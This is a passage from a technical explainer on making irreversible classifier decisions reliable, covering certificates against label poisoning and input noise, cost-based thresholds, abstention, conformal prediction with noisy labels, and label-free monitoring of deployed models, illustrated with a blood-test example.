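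When 20% of the labels could change and the worst set of changes could be chosen separately for each paper, no answer on this dataset was certified. But a model is trained only once, on one set of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also calculated the minimum share of answers that would stay the same under any single set of changes, which was more than 40% for the designs they compared. That figure helps in judging a whole system, but it is less useful for an irreversible decision about one person because it doesn't identify which answers would stay the same.

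*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 by penalising large weights so strongly that every training case has the same influence, whatever its label. The score is then a sum of labels, each multiplied by a similarity. With two classes, changing the most damaging labels first gives the exact result, as in the linear models. The method certified some answers for up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data.

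The same paper improves partition voting, which assumes that one changed label is always enough to change a vote. The bell-curve example shows how pessimistic this assumption can be. Suppose 50 copies of the simple program from the first section each learn from 50 healthy and 50 ill patients. For a patient at x = 3, all 50 answer 1, and partition voting certifies that answer against up to 24 changed labels out of 5,000. But relabelling every ill patient in one part as healthy, except the one with the highest reading, would typically move that part's boundary only to about 2.6, so its vote at x = 3 would not change.

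Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many labels must change to flip each model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would reverse the overall result. With one type of very wide network on CIFAR-10, half of the correct answers were certified for 219 changes when ten models voted, compared with 173 when 1,000 did. A single model trained on all the data could also have a much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. This is good evidence that splitting the data into many parts is often unnecessary. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 changes for the typical answer, though with different models and a slightly stricter measure.

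| Method | Data | Answers certified | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 1,000 models (Levine and Feizi) | CIFAR-10 | 50% of all, counting only correct ones | 392 (0.8%) |
| Random label flips (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50% of all, counting only correct ones | 175 (0.35%) |
| Exact, linear model (Meyer and colleagues) | Income | 50.7% of all, right or wrong | 1% |
| Exact, very wide network (Sabanayagam and colleagues) | Linked papers | 79.1% of all, counting only correct ones | 1 of 20 (5%) |
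| Vote of 10 very wide networks (Mohgaonkar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50% of the correct ones | 219 (0.4%) |

The certificates for very wide networks are exact only at infinite width. For a real network, the proof is an approximation whose quality depends on the network, though the difference in output from the infinite-width network shrinks as the width grows. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) published another approach that works with ordinary networks and tracks the range of values each weight could take during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these ranges can become too wide to prove anything after only a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

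### Certificates for distorted inputs

Cohen and colleagues' version of randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose answers can be proven to stay the same when an input is distorted by up to a stated amount.

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every feature of each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the answer of the new, smoothed classifier.
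3. From the vote, calculate a lower confidence bound p, a value that the true share of the leading answer exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change as long as the distortion is smaller than

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the section on repeat measurements. The size of a distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature.

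Suppose s is 0.5 and the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "ill". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 87%. Φ⁻¹(0.87) is 1.13, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.13, or about 0.56. This radius also holds only with 99.9% confidence, because an unlucky sample could make it too large.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced this vote, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the distortion. Moving the input a distance D towards that boundary lowers the leading share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - D/s), which stays above one half as long as D is less than the radius. The earlier formula linking errors in noise to the distance to the nearest wrong answer was only an estimate for curved boundaries. Here the same relation is a guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier, so developers have to use the vote in practice. Voting can also remove small wrong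 regions, such as one around a mislabelled training image, because most of the noisy copies fall outside them.

With a flat boundary, smoothing leaves the answers unchanged and the radius approaches the true distance as the number of copies grows. For the bell-curve example with s at 0.5, typical results are:

| | Case at x = 1.1 | Case at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 2 |
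| Noisy copies with the answer 1 | 58% | over 99.99% |
| Certified radius from 1,000 copies | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Certified radius from 100,000 copies | 0.09 | 1.8 |

Large networks have far more complicated boundaries, and smoothing was the first method to certify them on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy (the share of answers that are both correct and certified) of 49% at a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%, because larger radii require more noise.

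Later systems remove most of the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to estimate the noise in a picture. An ordinary pretrained classifier can then classify the cleaned copy. Carlini and colleagues introduced this combination in 2022 and reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

The cleaning is imperfect. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show, the classifier receives

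cleaned picture = original picture + s × (added noise - estimated noise)

so any mistake in the estimate produces pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. They search for the noise that misleads the classifier most and train the classifier on the results. With this training, they report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Cleaning the picture in several steps does not necessarily help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used an ImageNet classifier with an ordinary accuracy (accuracy on undistorted pictures) of 88.6% and found that extra steps lowered ordinary accuracy by adding more randomness. Voting among five cleaned versions of each copy raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy further.

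### Bounds that hold for every classifier

When two cases have similar readings but different correct answers, no method can certify both answers against much noise unless the classifier gets one wrong. Suppose a healthy patient has a reading of 1.8 and an ill patient has a reading of 1.7. A classifier that is right about both must change its answer somewhere between them, so at least one of the two answers has a certified radius of at most 0.05.

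Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*. The result applies to any inputs between which a distance can be defined. They also calculate how much accuracy is possible when similar inputs have different labels. For each selected case, their method collects the labels of cases that measurement error or label error could have confused with it, then measures how often those labels disagree.

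For a single group of N labels, the measure K is the share of label pairs that disagree, calculated as the number of disagreeing pairs multiplied by 2/(N(N-1)). In a group of ten with seven labels of "ill" and three of "healthy", 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so K is 0.47. The theorem bounds the best possible accuracy between 1-K and 1-K/2, which here is between 53% and 77%. Answering "ill" for everyone in the group gives 70% accuracy.

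Developers can do the calculation before training because it needs no trained model. It also doesn't assume that the cases are a random sample. The bounds show when high accuracy and large certified radii can't both be achieved, but they don't certify individual answers. They apply to the regrouped data, and they depend on the chosen distance and on how close two cases must be to count as confusable.

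### Limits of certificates and possible remedies

A certified answer can be wrong. The program from the first section that always answers 1 would be certified against every error. Most studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test answers that are both certified and correct. Calculating this requires trustworthy test labels, and it doesn't show which certified answers are wrong for new patients.

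Class overlap makes this problem worse and also limits how many answers can be certified at all. In the bell-curve example with the best boundary, the requirement that no sensor error up to 0.5 may change the answer divides patients as follows:

| | One blood test | With the independent companion test |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and right | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| Certified and wrong | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Impossible to certify | 24.2% | 15.3% |

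With one test, about one certified answer in eleven is wrong. A better certification method would not change any of these numbers, because they follow from the boundary and the two bell curves. The companion test from the first section improves all three. (For two tests, the limit of 0.5 applies to the combined distance.)

Certificates also cover only the stated kind and size of error. Real sensor faults can be much larger, especially in photographs. On the scale that Cohen and colleagues use, a radius of 1 allows one colour value in one pixel to change from zero to full brightness, or 1,000 values to change by 8 levels out of 255 each. Brightening a whole ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels by a single level, which nobody would notice, is a distortion of about 1.5. That is three times the radius of 0.5 in the accuracy figures above, so a certificate with that radius gives no protection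 against a wrong exposure.

The errors don't have to be independent from pixel to pixel, even though the noise added during smoothing is. The certificate covers every distortion within the radius, including one that affects all pixels together. But such distortions quickly add up to more than the radius.

Researchers have responded by changing the shape of the certified region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that use different amounts of noise in different directions, which can allow larger errors in some features than in others. Cohen and colleagues argue that pictures with more pixels can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, so the radius can grow with the resolution. Levine and Feizi nevertheless cite several negative results on how smoothing scales to inputs with many features. The problem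 hardly arises for a blood test with one or two features, where the certified radius can easily exceed the instrument maker's stated error.

A label certificate holds only if the patient's reading is exact, and an input certificate holds only if the model is fixed. An answer with both certificates could still change if the reading and some training labels were both wrong. Developers who expect both kinds of error need a proof that covers them together.

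Certifying answers takes more computation and lowers accuracy, and the computation is easier to reduce. Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 times as much computation per answer as the original classifier, and partition voting can require 1,000 trained models. For a single irreversible decision, the extra computation may matter little compared with a mistake. The loss of accuracy matters more because it affects every patient, including those whose answers were already stable. Developers should therefore compare the certified classifier with the ordinary one on correctly labelled cases before replacing it.

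## Deciding whether to act, wait or abstain when the act cannot be undone

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong, and even an answer that is probably right may not justify an operation. Whether to act also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the posterior of class 1. Acting on a case that belongs to class 0 costs C1, and failing to act on a case that belongs to class 1 costs C2. The expected cost of acting is then (1-p)C1, and the expected cost of not acting is pC2. Acting is cheaper if

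p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

When the costs are equal, the threshold is one half. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the rule for any table of costs and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money.

Suppose class 1 in the bell-curve example calls for an operation, and operating on a healthy patient is 19 times as bad as leaving an ill one untreated. The threshold for operating is then 19/20, or 0.95, which the posterior reaches at x = 2.47. Surgeons who follow this rule operate on 32% of ill patients and 0.7% of healthy ones. If leaving one ill patient untreated counts as one unit of harm, the rule causes about 40 units per 100 patients. Operating on nobody causes 50, and using the most accurate boundary, x = 1, causes 159, about three times as much as operating on nobody.

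The threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, even though most of the payments it refuses may be legitimate.

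A high threshold requires accurate probabilities at the extremes, where many models are overconfident. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If such a classifier received the same blood reading twice under two names, it would count the evidence twice, and its score of 95% would correspond to a true posterior of 81%. It would still rank the patients correctly, so developers could fix the rule by finding the right threshold on cases with reliable labels.

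### How wrong labels change the threshold

*Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) shows that uniform label noise leaves the decision boundary in place at a threshold of one half but moves it at other thresholds. If annotators get a share r of all labels wrong, then by the earlier correction formula a learned score of t corresponds to a true posterior of (t - r) / (1 - 2r).

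With t at 0.95, this has a drastic effect in the example:

| Labels wrong | True posterior at a learned score of 95% | Boundary | Ill patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 2.47 | 32% |
| 1% | 95.9% | 2.58 | 28% |
| 3% | 97.9% | 2.91 | 18% |
| 4% | 98.9% | 3.26 | 10% |
| 5% or more | cannot exceed 95% | none | 0% |

With 10% of labels wrong, the learned score never exceeds 90%, so nobody reaches the threshold for the operation. Measuring accuracy at the usual threshold of one half would not reveal this problem.

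If the threshold for acting is below one half, uniform label noise makes a rule act too often. In an example from Tripathi and Hemachandra, a simple boundary perfectly separates two class 0 cases from one class 1 case. When 42% of labels are wrong, each class 0 case has a 42% chance of being labeled 1. That is above a threshold of 30%, so the best rule for the noisy labels acts on all three cases.

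The effect of one-sided errors can depend heavily on their direction. If annotators label 20% of the ill patients healthy, the learned score never exceeds 80%, so the surgeons never operate. If they instead label 20% of the healthy patients ill, a score of 95% corresponds to a true posterior of 93.75%, and the boundary moves only to 2.35. The share of healthy patients who get the operation rises from 0.7% to 0.9%. The change is small because annotators have few healthy patients to mislabel at such high readings.

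Label errors that concentrate at high readings are more dangerous. Suppose annotators label everyone with a reading above 2 as ill. Only 1.1% of all labels are then wrong, but the classifier learns a score of 100% for those patients, and 2.3% of healthy patients get the operation, more than three times as many as before.

An analyst who knows the error rates can move the threshold to compensate. For 10% uniform noise, the right threshold on the learned score is 0.86. But this correction is much more sensitive to errors in the assumed noise rate than the correction for a threshold of one half. The audit of 400 labels described earlier gave an interval of 7% to 13% for the error rate. An analyst who assumed 7% would put the boundary at 3.05 and treat only 15% of ill patients. Assuming 13% would put it at 2.20 and double the share of healthy patients treated, to 1.4%.

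Some methods estimate the error rates from the noisy labels alone. A common one finds the case with the highest learned score and assumes its true class is certain. A score of 90% would then mean that annotators mislabel 10% of the class. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that one badly estimated score can ruin the result. They instead pick a group of cases that nearly all carry the same label and count the exceptions.

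Choosing a smaller group excludes more of the healthy patients but makes the estimate less precise. In the bell-curve example with 10,000 patients, the 1% with the highest readings are almost all ill, but a rate estimated from those 100 patients has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Using the highest 10% reduces the standard error to 1 point, but about 1% of that group is healthy, which makes the estimated rate nearly a point too high. The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so it would not detect the concentrated errors described above. Finding those requires relabelling cases near the threshold for action, which is 2.47 here, rather than near the boundary at 1.

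### Withholding an answer

Besides operating or doing nothing, a classifier can abstain and pass the case to a person, a further test or a default action. The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes, in which each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each abstention has a loss of c. The classifier answers 1 if p is above 1-c, answers 0 if p is below c, and abstains in between.

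Let c be the penalty for abstaining, on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. With c at 0.05, the classifier in the example abstains between x = -0.47 and x = 2.47, which covers 67% of patients. With c at 0.2, it abstains on 33% of patients, and 6.8% of the answers it gives are wrong. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining never lowers the expected penalty.

The same reasoning works with unequal losses. Suppose a decisive further test carries a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated. Testing then has the lowest expected loss for posteriors between 20% and 98.9%, and the expected loss per 100 patients falls from 40 to 15. The threshold for operating at once rises from 95% to 98.9% because the alternative to operating is now testing, which is better than doing nothing.

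Developers who can't say how bad an abstention is compared with an error often set a limit on errors instead. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) choose the threshold so that the selective risk stays below a limit with high probability. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the recorded label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with ImageNet's labels, about 12% of which the later relabelling found wrong.

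To guarantee a low error rate on the cases a classifier answers, developers count its errors on the answered cases in a held-out set and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate. Even if the set has 25 answered cases and no errors, they can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below 11.3%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 error-free answers, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The labels must also be nearly perfect. If 1% of them are wrong at random, even a flawless classifier appears to make errors on 1% of cases, and this method can't certify a lower rate.

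A classifier can have a low selective risk even if some of its answers are much less reliable than the average. In the bell-curve example, a classifier can answer 57% of cases with an error rate of 5%. But the least certain of those answers, at x = 0.1 and x = 1.9, are wrong 14% of the time, because easier cases bring the average down. For an irreversible decision, the cost threshold therefore has to apply to each case's posterior.

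The average error rate also depends on the mix of cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a confidence threshold for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, intended to keep its error rate on school science questions below 10%. They chose the threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, where hard questions were those on which the model itself had low confidence. When half of the test questions were hard, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. The figure was 31% when difficulty was defined by another model's confidence. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group reduced these figures to 0% and 2%.

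Which answers a classifier withholds also depends on the confidence score used to rank them. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. If a model is more confident about some wrong answers than about many right ones, rescaling all its scores leaves them in the same order, and the classifier still gives those wrong answers before the right ones. Rabanser instead measures disagreement among versions of a model saved at different points in one training run, which avoids training many models. Answers could also be ranked by the mistake scores of Nagaraj and colleagues. In the earlier test of withholding 40% of answers, using these scores instead of the model's own confidence also reduced unforeseen mistakes among the remaining answers by 5.9%.

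### Conformal prediction with wrong labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%.

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is high if the model finds its label unlikely, such as one minus the predicted probability of that label.
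3. Find the value that 95% of these scores do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the number of cases.
4. For a new case, list every class whose score is no higher than this value.

The guarantee holds for any model if new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases and the labels are correct. With two classes, a list containing both amounts to abstaining.

In the bell-curve example, requiring 95% coverage gives both classes to the 31% of patients between x = 0.36 and x = 1.64 and a single class to the rest. An answer containing both classes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the single answers, and 7.3% of those are wrong. The 95% therefore describes all patients together, not the chance that a single answer is right, and surgeons should not compare it with their threshold of 0.95.

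Random errors in the calibration labels usually make the sets too large. If 10% of those labels are wrong in the example, the method lists both classes for 59% of patients, and the sets contain the true class 98.8% of the time. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found the same effect on the CIFAR-10H photographs when they calibrated with the label of a single annotator, who differed from the majority on about 5% of images. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, rather than the intended 90%. A coverage guarantee is of limited use, however, if the predictions become too wide to inform a decision, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) observes.

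Salem and colleagues show how high the price can be for selective classification. They flipped some of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B at random and kept the error limit at 10%:

| Calibration labels flipped | Questions answered | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

With 10% of labels flipped, even perfect answers appear wrong 10% of the time, so the program can hardly ever confirm that it is within the limit. The 8.5% is an average over trials with a standard deviation of 17 points, which suggests that the model answered only when the calibration sample happened to contain few flipped labels. (The paper presents this as a test of its new method with separate thresholds for groups. But the figures without noise match those of the ordinary method with one threshold, and the new method answered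 only 47.8%.)

Salem and colleagues call this loss of answers a desirable property, because the system becomes cautious instead of unsafe. That is reasonable if somebody else can handle the unanswered questions. Even without noise, the ordinary method exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, when the target was 5%. One likely reason is that it tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most generous one that passes, which makes it more likely to keep one that passed by luck. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for such a search and covers both the error rate and the share of cases answered.

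Label noise can also make the sets too small, and then the guarantee fails. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a general formula for calibration that sets a separate limit for each class. Apart from a small term for sample size, the true coverage of a class equals the intended coverage plus the average of

(share of true members of the class whose score is within the limit) - (the same share among cases labelled as that class)

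If this difference is positive, the sets are too cautious. If it is negative, they miss the true class too often.

Suppose annotators in the bell-curve example label every ill patient with a reading below 1 healthy, perhaps because those patients look healthy. The patients labelled ill then all have readings above 1, and 95% of them have readings above 1.16. But only 80% of the patients who really are ill have readings that high, so coverage of ill patients is 15 points below the 95% calculated from the labels. These errors are dangerous because they make the labels agree with the classifier and hide its mistakes.

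In a ten-class simulation by Einbinder and colleagues, coverage fell below the target when annotators gave cases from the rarest class the label of the most common one. They note that such errors are not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may label rare abnormal cases as normal. But they conclude that users should generally feel safe with noisy calibration labels, which seems too reassuring for an irreversible decision. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) cites a more precise condition for the coverage guarantee to carry over to the true labels, which is that wrong labels tend to raise the scores. Checking that condition requires some correctly labelled cases.

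If the noise is uniform and its rate is known, developers can correct the guarantee without any clean labels. Suppose a share e of the labels has been replaced by a class drawn at random from all k classes. A random class is in the set with a probability equal to the average set size divided by k, so

true coverage = (coverage of noisy labels - e × average set size / k) / (1 - e)

Flipping 10% of labels between two classes is the same as replacing 20% with random labels. In the example, the average set has 1.59 classes, and the formula gives (0.95 - 0.2 × 0.797) / 0.8, or 98.8%, as before. Developers can then tighten the limit until the true coverage is 95%. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends this correction to other error rates between classes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests estimating an unknown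 noise rate during training. Both methods assume that errors do not depend on the features, so neither would work in the last example.

A cruder safeguard works for any pattern of errors. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, a prediction set that contains the recorded label 95% of the time must contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that such an adjustment is very useful, since the amount of noise is hard to estimate, but relabelling a random sample provides an estimate.

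Another option is to clean the calibration labels. Liu and colleagues got smaller prediction sets after cleaning at all four calibration sizes they tried, from 500 to 9,500 cases. But a cleaning method that deletes correctly labelled hard cases makes the calibration set too easy, which has the same result as annotators hiding the classifier's mistakes.

### The value of waiting

If an act is irreversible and more information is coming, acting now gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that the simple threshold leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed this in 1974. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

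The independent companion blood test from the first section is an example. At x = 2.6 the posterior is 96.1%, just above the threshold. The table compares operating immediately with waiting for the second result and then following the cost rule. Costs are again in units of one untreated ill patient.

| First reading | Posterior | Cost of operating now | Cost after the second test | Value of waiting |
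|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Surgeons should wait if the combined loss from the test and the delay is less than the value in the last column. If that loss is 0.2, the posterior needed to operate at once rises from 95% to about 98%. There would be no reason to wait if the operation could be undone without loss after a bad second result. Waiting also has no value if the new information could not change the decision.

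Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, is a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. It adds up the evidence after each observation and stops once the total crosses an upper or lower limit. In the example, an exact reading x adds 2(x-1) to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), and the 95% threshold corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. A first reading of 1.8 gives log-odds of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If a second, independent test gives a reading of 1.9, the total rises to 3.4, or 96.8%, which is high enough to operate.

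Stopping early when the evidence is clear reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose each test is much weaker, with the means of the two classes only half a standard deviation apart. A plan with a fixed number of tests needs 52 per patient to treat at most 1% of healthy patients and miss at most 10% of ill ones. Wald's sequential test needs about 32 on average for ill patients and 20 for healthy ones.

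This addition is valid only if each observation is new evidence, and repeat readings of the same substance mostly aren't. Suppose a patient's true level is 1.5, which means a 73% chance of illness, and the sensor has its usual error of 0.5. A program that treated four readings of about 1.5 as four independent tests would arrive at a posterior of 96% and recommend the operation, although 27% of such patients are healthy. Repeat readings only remove sensor error:

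| Evidence | Error rate at the most accurate boundary | Ill patients treated at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy reading | 18.6% | 23% |
| Average of four noisy readings | 16.6% | 29% |
| Unlimited readings | 15.9% | 32% |
| Exact readings of both blood tests | 7.9% | 65% |

In every row, the surgeons operate on 0.6% or 0.7% of healthy patients. Only a new kind of evidence, such as the companion test, improves on the results in the third row.

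The same caution applies to asking a model the same question many times. *BARS* (2026) describes a method that samples repeatedly to find the majority answer and abstains if the evidence suggests the question is too hard to settle within its budget. This is a sensible way to limit sampling, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

Hospitals also have to decide which patients should get an expensive test. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers patients who arrive one at a time. For each patient, the hospital either pays for a test that reveals the truth or relies on a prediction, and it must keep the overall error rate below a limit. If the hospital knows the risk model and the limit only has to hold on average, the best plan is to test the patients nearest the boundary, because each test costs the same and those patients' predictions are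 the most likely to be wrong. In the bell-curve example, testing the nearest 31% of patients lowers the overall error rate from 15.9% to 5%, and testing the nearest 62% lowers it to 1%.

A hospital that learns the risk model as it goes can, with high probability, keep the error rate below the limit at every stage by testing somewhat more patients than it would if it already knew the model. Baharav and colleagues prove that the number of extra tests grows only with the square root of the number of patients, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that the risk follows an S-shaped curve and that the test is never wrong. It also counts both kinds of error equally, so a hospital that considers one kind worse would need to change the rule.

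In early classification, the measurements of a single case arrive over time, like the frames of a video. A rule that decides as soon as confidence passes a fixed threshold does not account for how much the next measurements would help or how much harm the delay would do. A better rule compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding at each later moment. If the decision cannot be undone, the comparison has to include the chance that later measurements would have changed it.

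### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Inaction can also do irreversible harm, though much of this section has treated it as the safe default. A missed cancer can spread beyond cure, and a car that brakes too late can't undo the collision. The cost rule allows for this, since C2 can be larger than C1. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes how to infer the ratio of C2 to C1 from a patient's choice. A man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the reverse of the ratio for the operation.

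Decisions about one patient can therefore need several thresholds. In the example, doctors might order a further test above 5% and operate only above 95%. A biopsy can do harm, but it leaves more choices open than removing an organ. Such an intermediate step, where one exists, is often the best response when the posterior is neither very low nor very high.

Label noise affects the two thresholds in opposite ways. With 10% uniform noise, the learned score is never below 10%, so every patient would get the further test and none would get the operation. The test results would still help the doctors, unless the doctors simply fed them into a model trained on the same noisy labels.

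Sometimes there is little time for an intermediate step. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres while its camera records ten frames at 30 frames per second. Those frames also add little evidence if the same glare or dirt on the lens affects them all. Developers have to decide in advance what the car does when its classifier abstains. Slowing down gently leaves more options than emergency braking or continuing at full speed, though it isn't safe in every situation.

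Passing a case to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The two experts in the chest X-ray audit disagreed on about 20% of the images. Suppose the further test, which adds a loss of 0.2, is a human reviewer who is wrong about 5% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and that doctors follow the reviewer's verdict. Referral then has the lowest expected loss only when the posterior probability of illness is between 61% and 98.6%, compared with 20% to 98.9% for a perfect test. The lower limit, below which doing nothing is better, rises so much because an unnecessary operation does 19 times the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated.

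The 5% should be the reviewer's error rate on referred cases, which are harder than average. A hospital can measure it by checking a sample of the reviewer's decisions against a stronger test or the eventual outcome. The reviewer also needs information that the classifier lacked.

Abstention can also deny people a service. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can make a model appear uncertain about chosen cases while its overall accuracy stays high. Even when the operator is honest, a group with noisier labels or fewer training cases may get fewer answers and longer delays. Hospitals should therefore record how often the classifier abstains in each group of patients and what happens to patients after it abstains.

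## Watching a deployed classifier and learning from accidents

Once a classifier is in use, patients change, sensors age and correct labels often arrive late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that labels are expensive in healthcare, and that they may not exist yet when a model predicts distant events. Staff therefore have to watch quantities they can calculate without correct labels.

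### Signals that need no labels

Suppose a clinic in the bell-curve example measures 400 patients each week. It measures each patient twice with its usual sensor, which has a random error of 0.5, and once with a second sensor of the same quality. Staff count how many readings lie close to the boundary and how many patients get two different answers. They also calculate the average difference between the sensors, and estimate the usual sensor's random error from how much its two readings of each patient differ.

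The clinic sets the alarm level for each signal at its normal value plus three standard errors. The normal flip rate is 13.5%, as in the earlier repeat-measurement test, and its standard error with 400 patients is 1.7 percentage points. The alarm level is therefore 18.6%, or 75 or more patients with conflicting answers. Chance alone produces that many in about 0.2% of normal weeks, or one false alarm in ten years. An alarm at two standard errors, or 68 patients, would go off by chance in 2.7% of weeks, more than once a year.

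The higher level makes the alarm slower. If the sensor's error grows to 0.75, the flip rate rises to 19.8% and the alarm has a 72% chance of going off each week. If the error grows only to 0.6, the flip rate is 16.1% and the alarm takes 11 weeks on average to go off. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the same trade-off for error rates. It treats monitoring as a repeated test of whether the risk has risen too far above its normal level and measures speed by the average time to an alarm.

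The signals detect very different faults. The last three columns give the chance of an alarm in any one week:

| Signal | Normal value | Alarm level | Sensor error grows to 0.6 | Usual sensor reads 0.5 too high | Ill patients come earlier, with a mean of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within 0.2 of the boundary | 9.6% | 14.0% | under 1% | under 1% | 5% |
| Patients with two different answers | 13.5% | 18.6% | 9% | under 1% | 8% |
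| Average difference between the sensors | 0 | 0.11 either way | under 1% | nearly 100% | under 1% |
| Estimated random error | 0.50 | 0.55 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Estimating the sensor's error directly works far better than counting flips because every pair of readings contributes to the estimate, including pairs far from the boundary. The flip rate is still worth recording because it shows how many decisions the noise affects.

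None of the four signals is good at detecting the change in patients, although that change raises the error rate from 18.6% to 25.6%. Staff could also watch the share of patients who get the answer 1, which would rise from 50% to 62% either if the sensor started reading 0.5 too high or if the share of ill patients rose from 50% to 69%. Staff need the second sensor or a reference object to tell these two causes apart.

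Operators can also compare model versions. Versions with boundaries at 0.8 and 1.2 disagree on exactly the readings within 0.2 of the best boundary, so in this example their disagreement rate behaves like the first row of the table. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* bases its method, D3M, on model disagreement because methods that detect any change in the inputs also raise alarms over harmless changes. Under certain assumptions, D3M provably detects harmful changes from a limited sample and raises no alarm during harmless ones.

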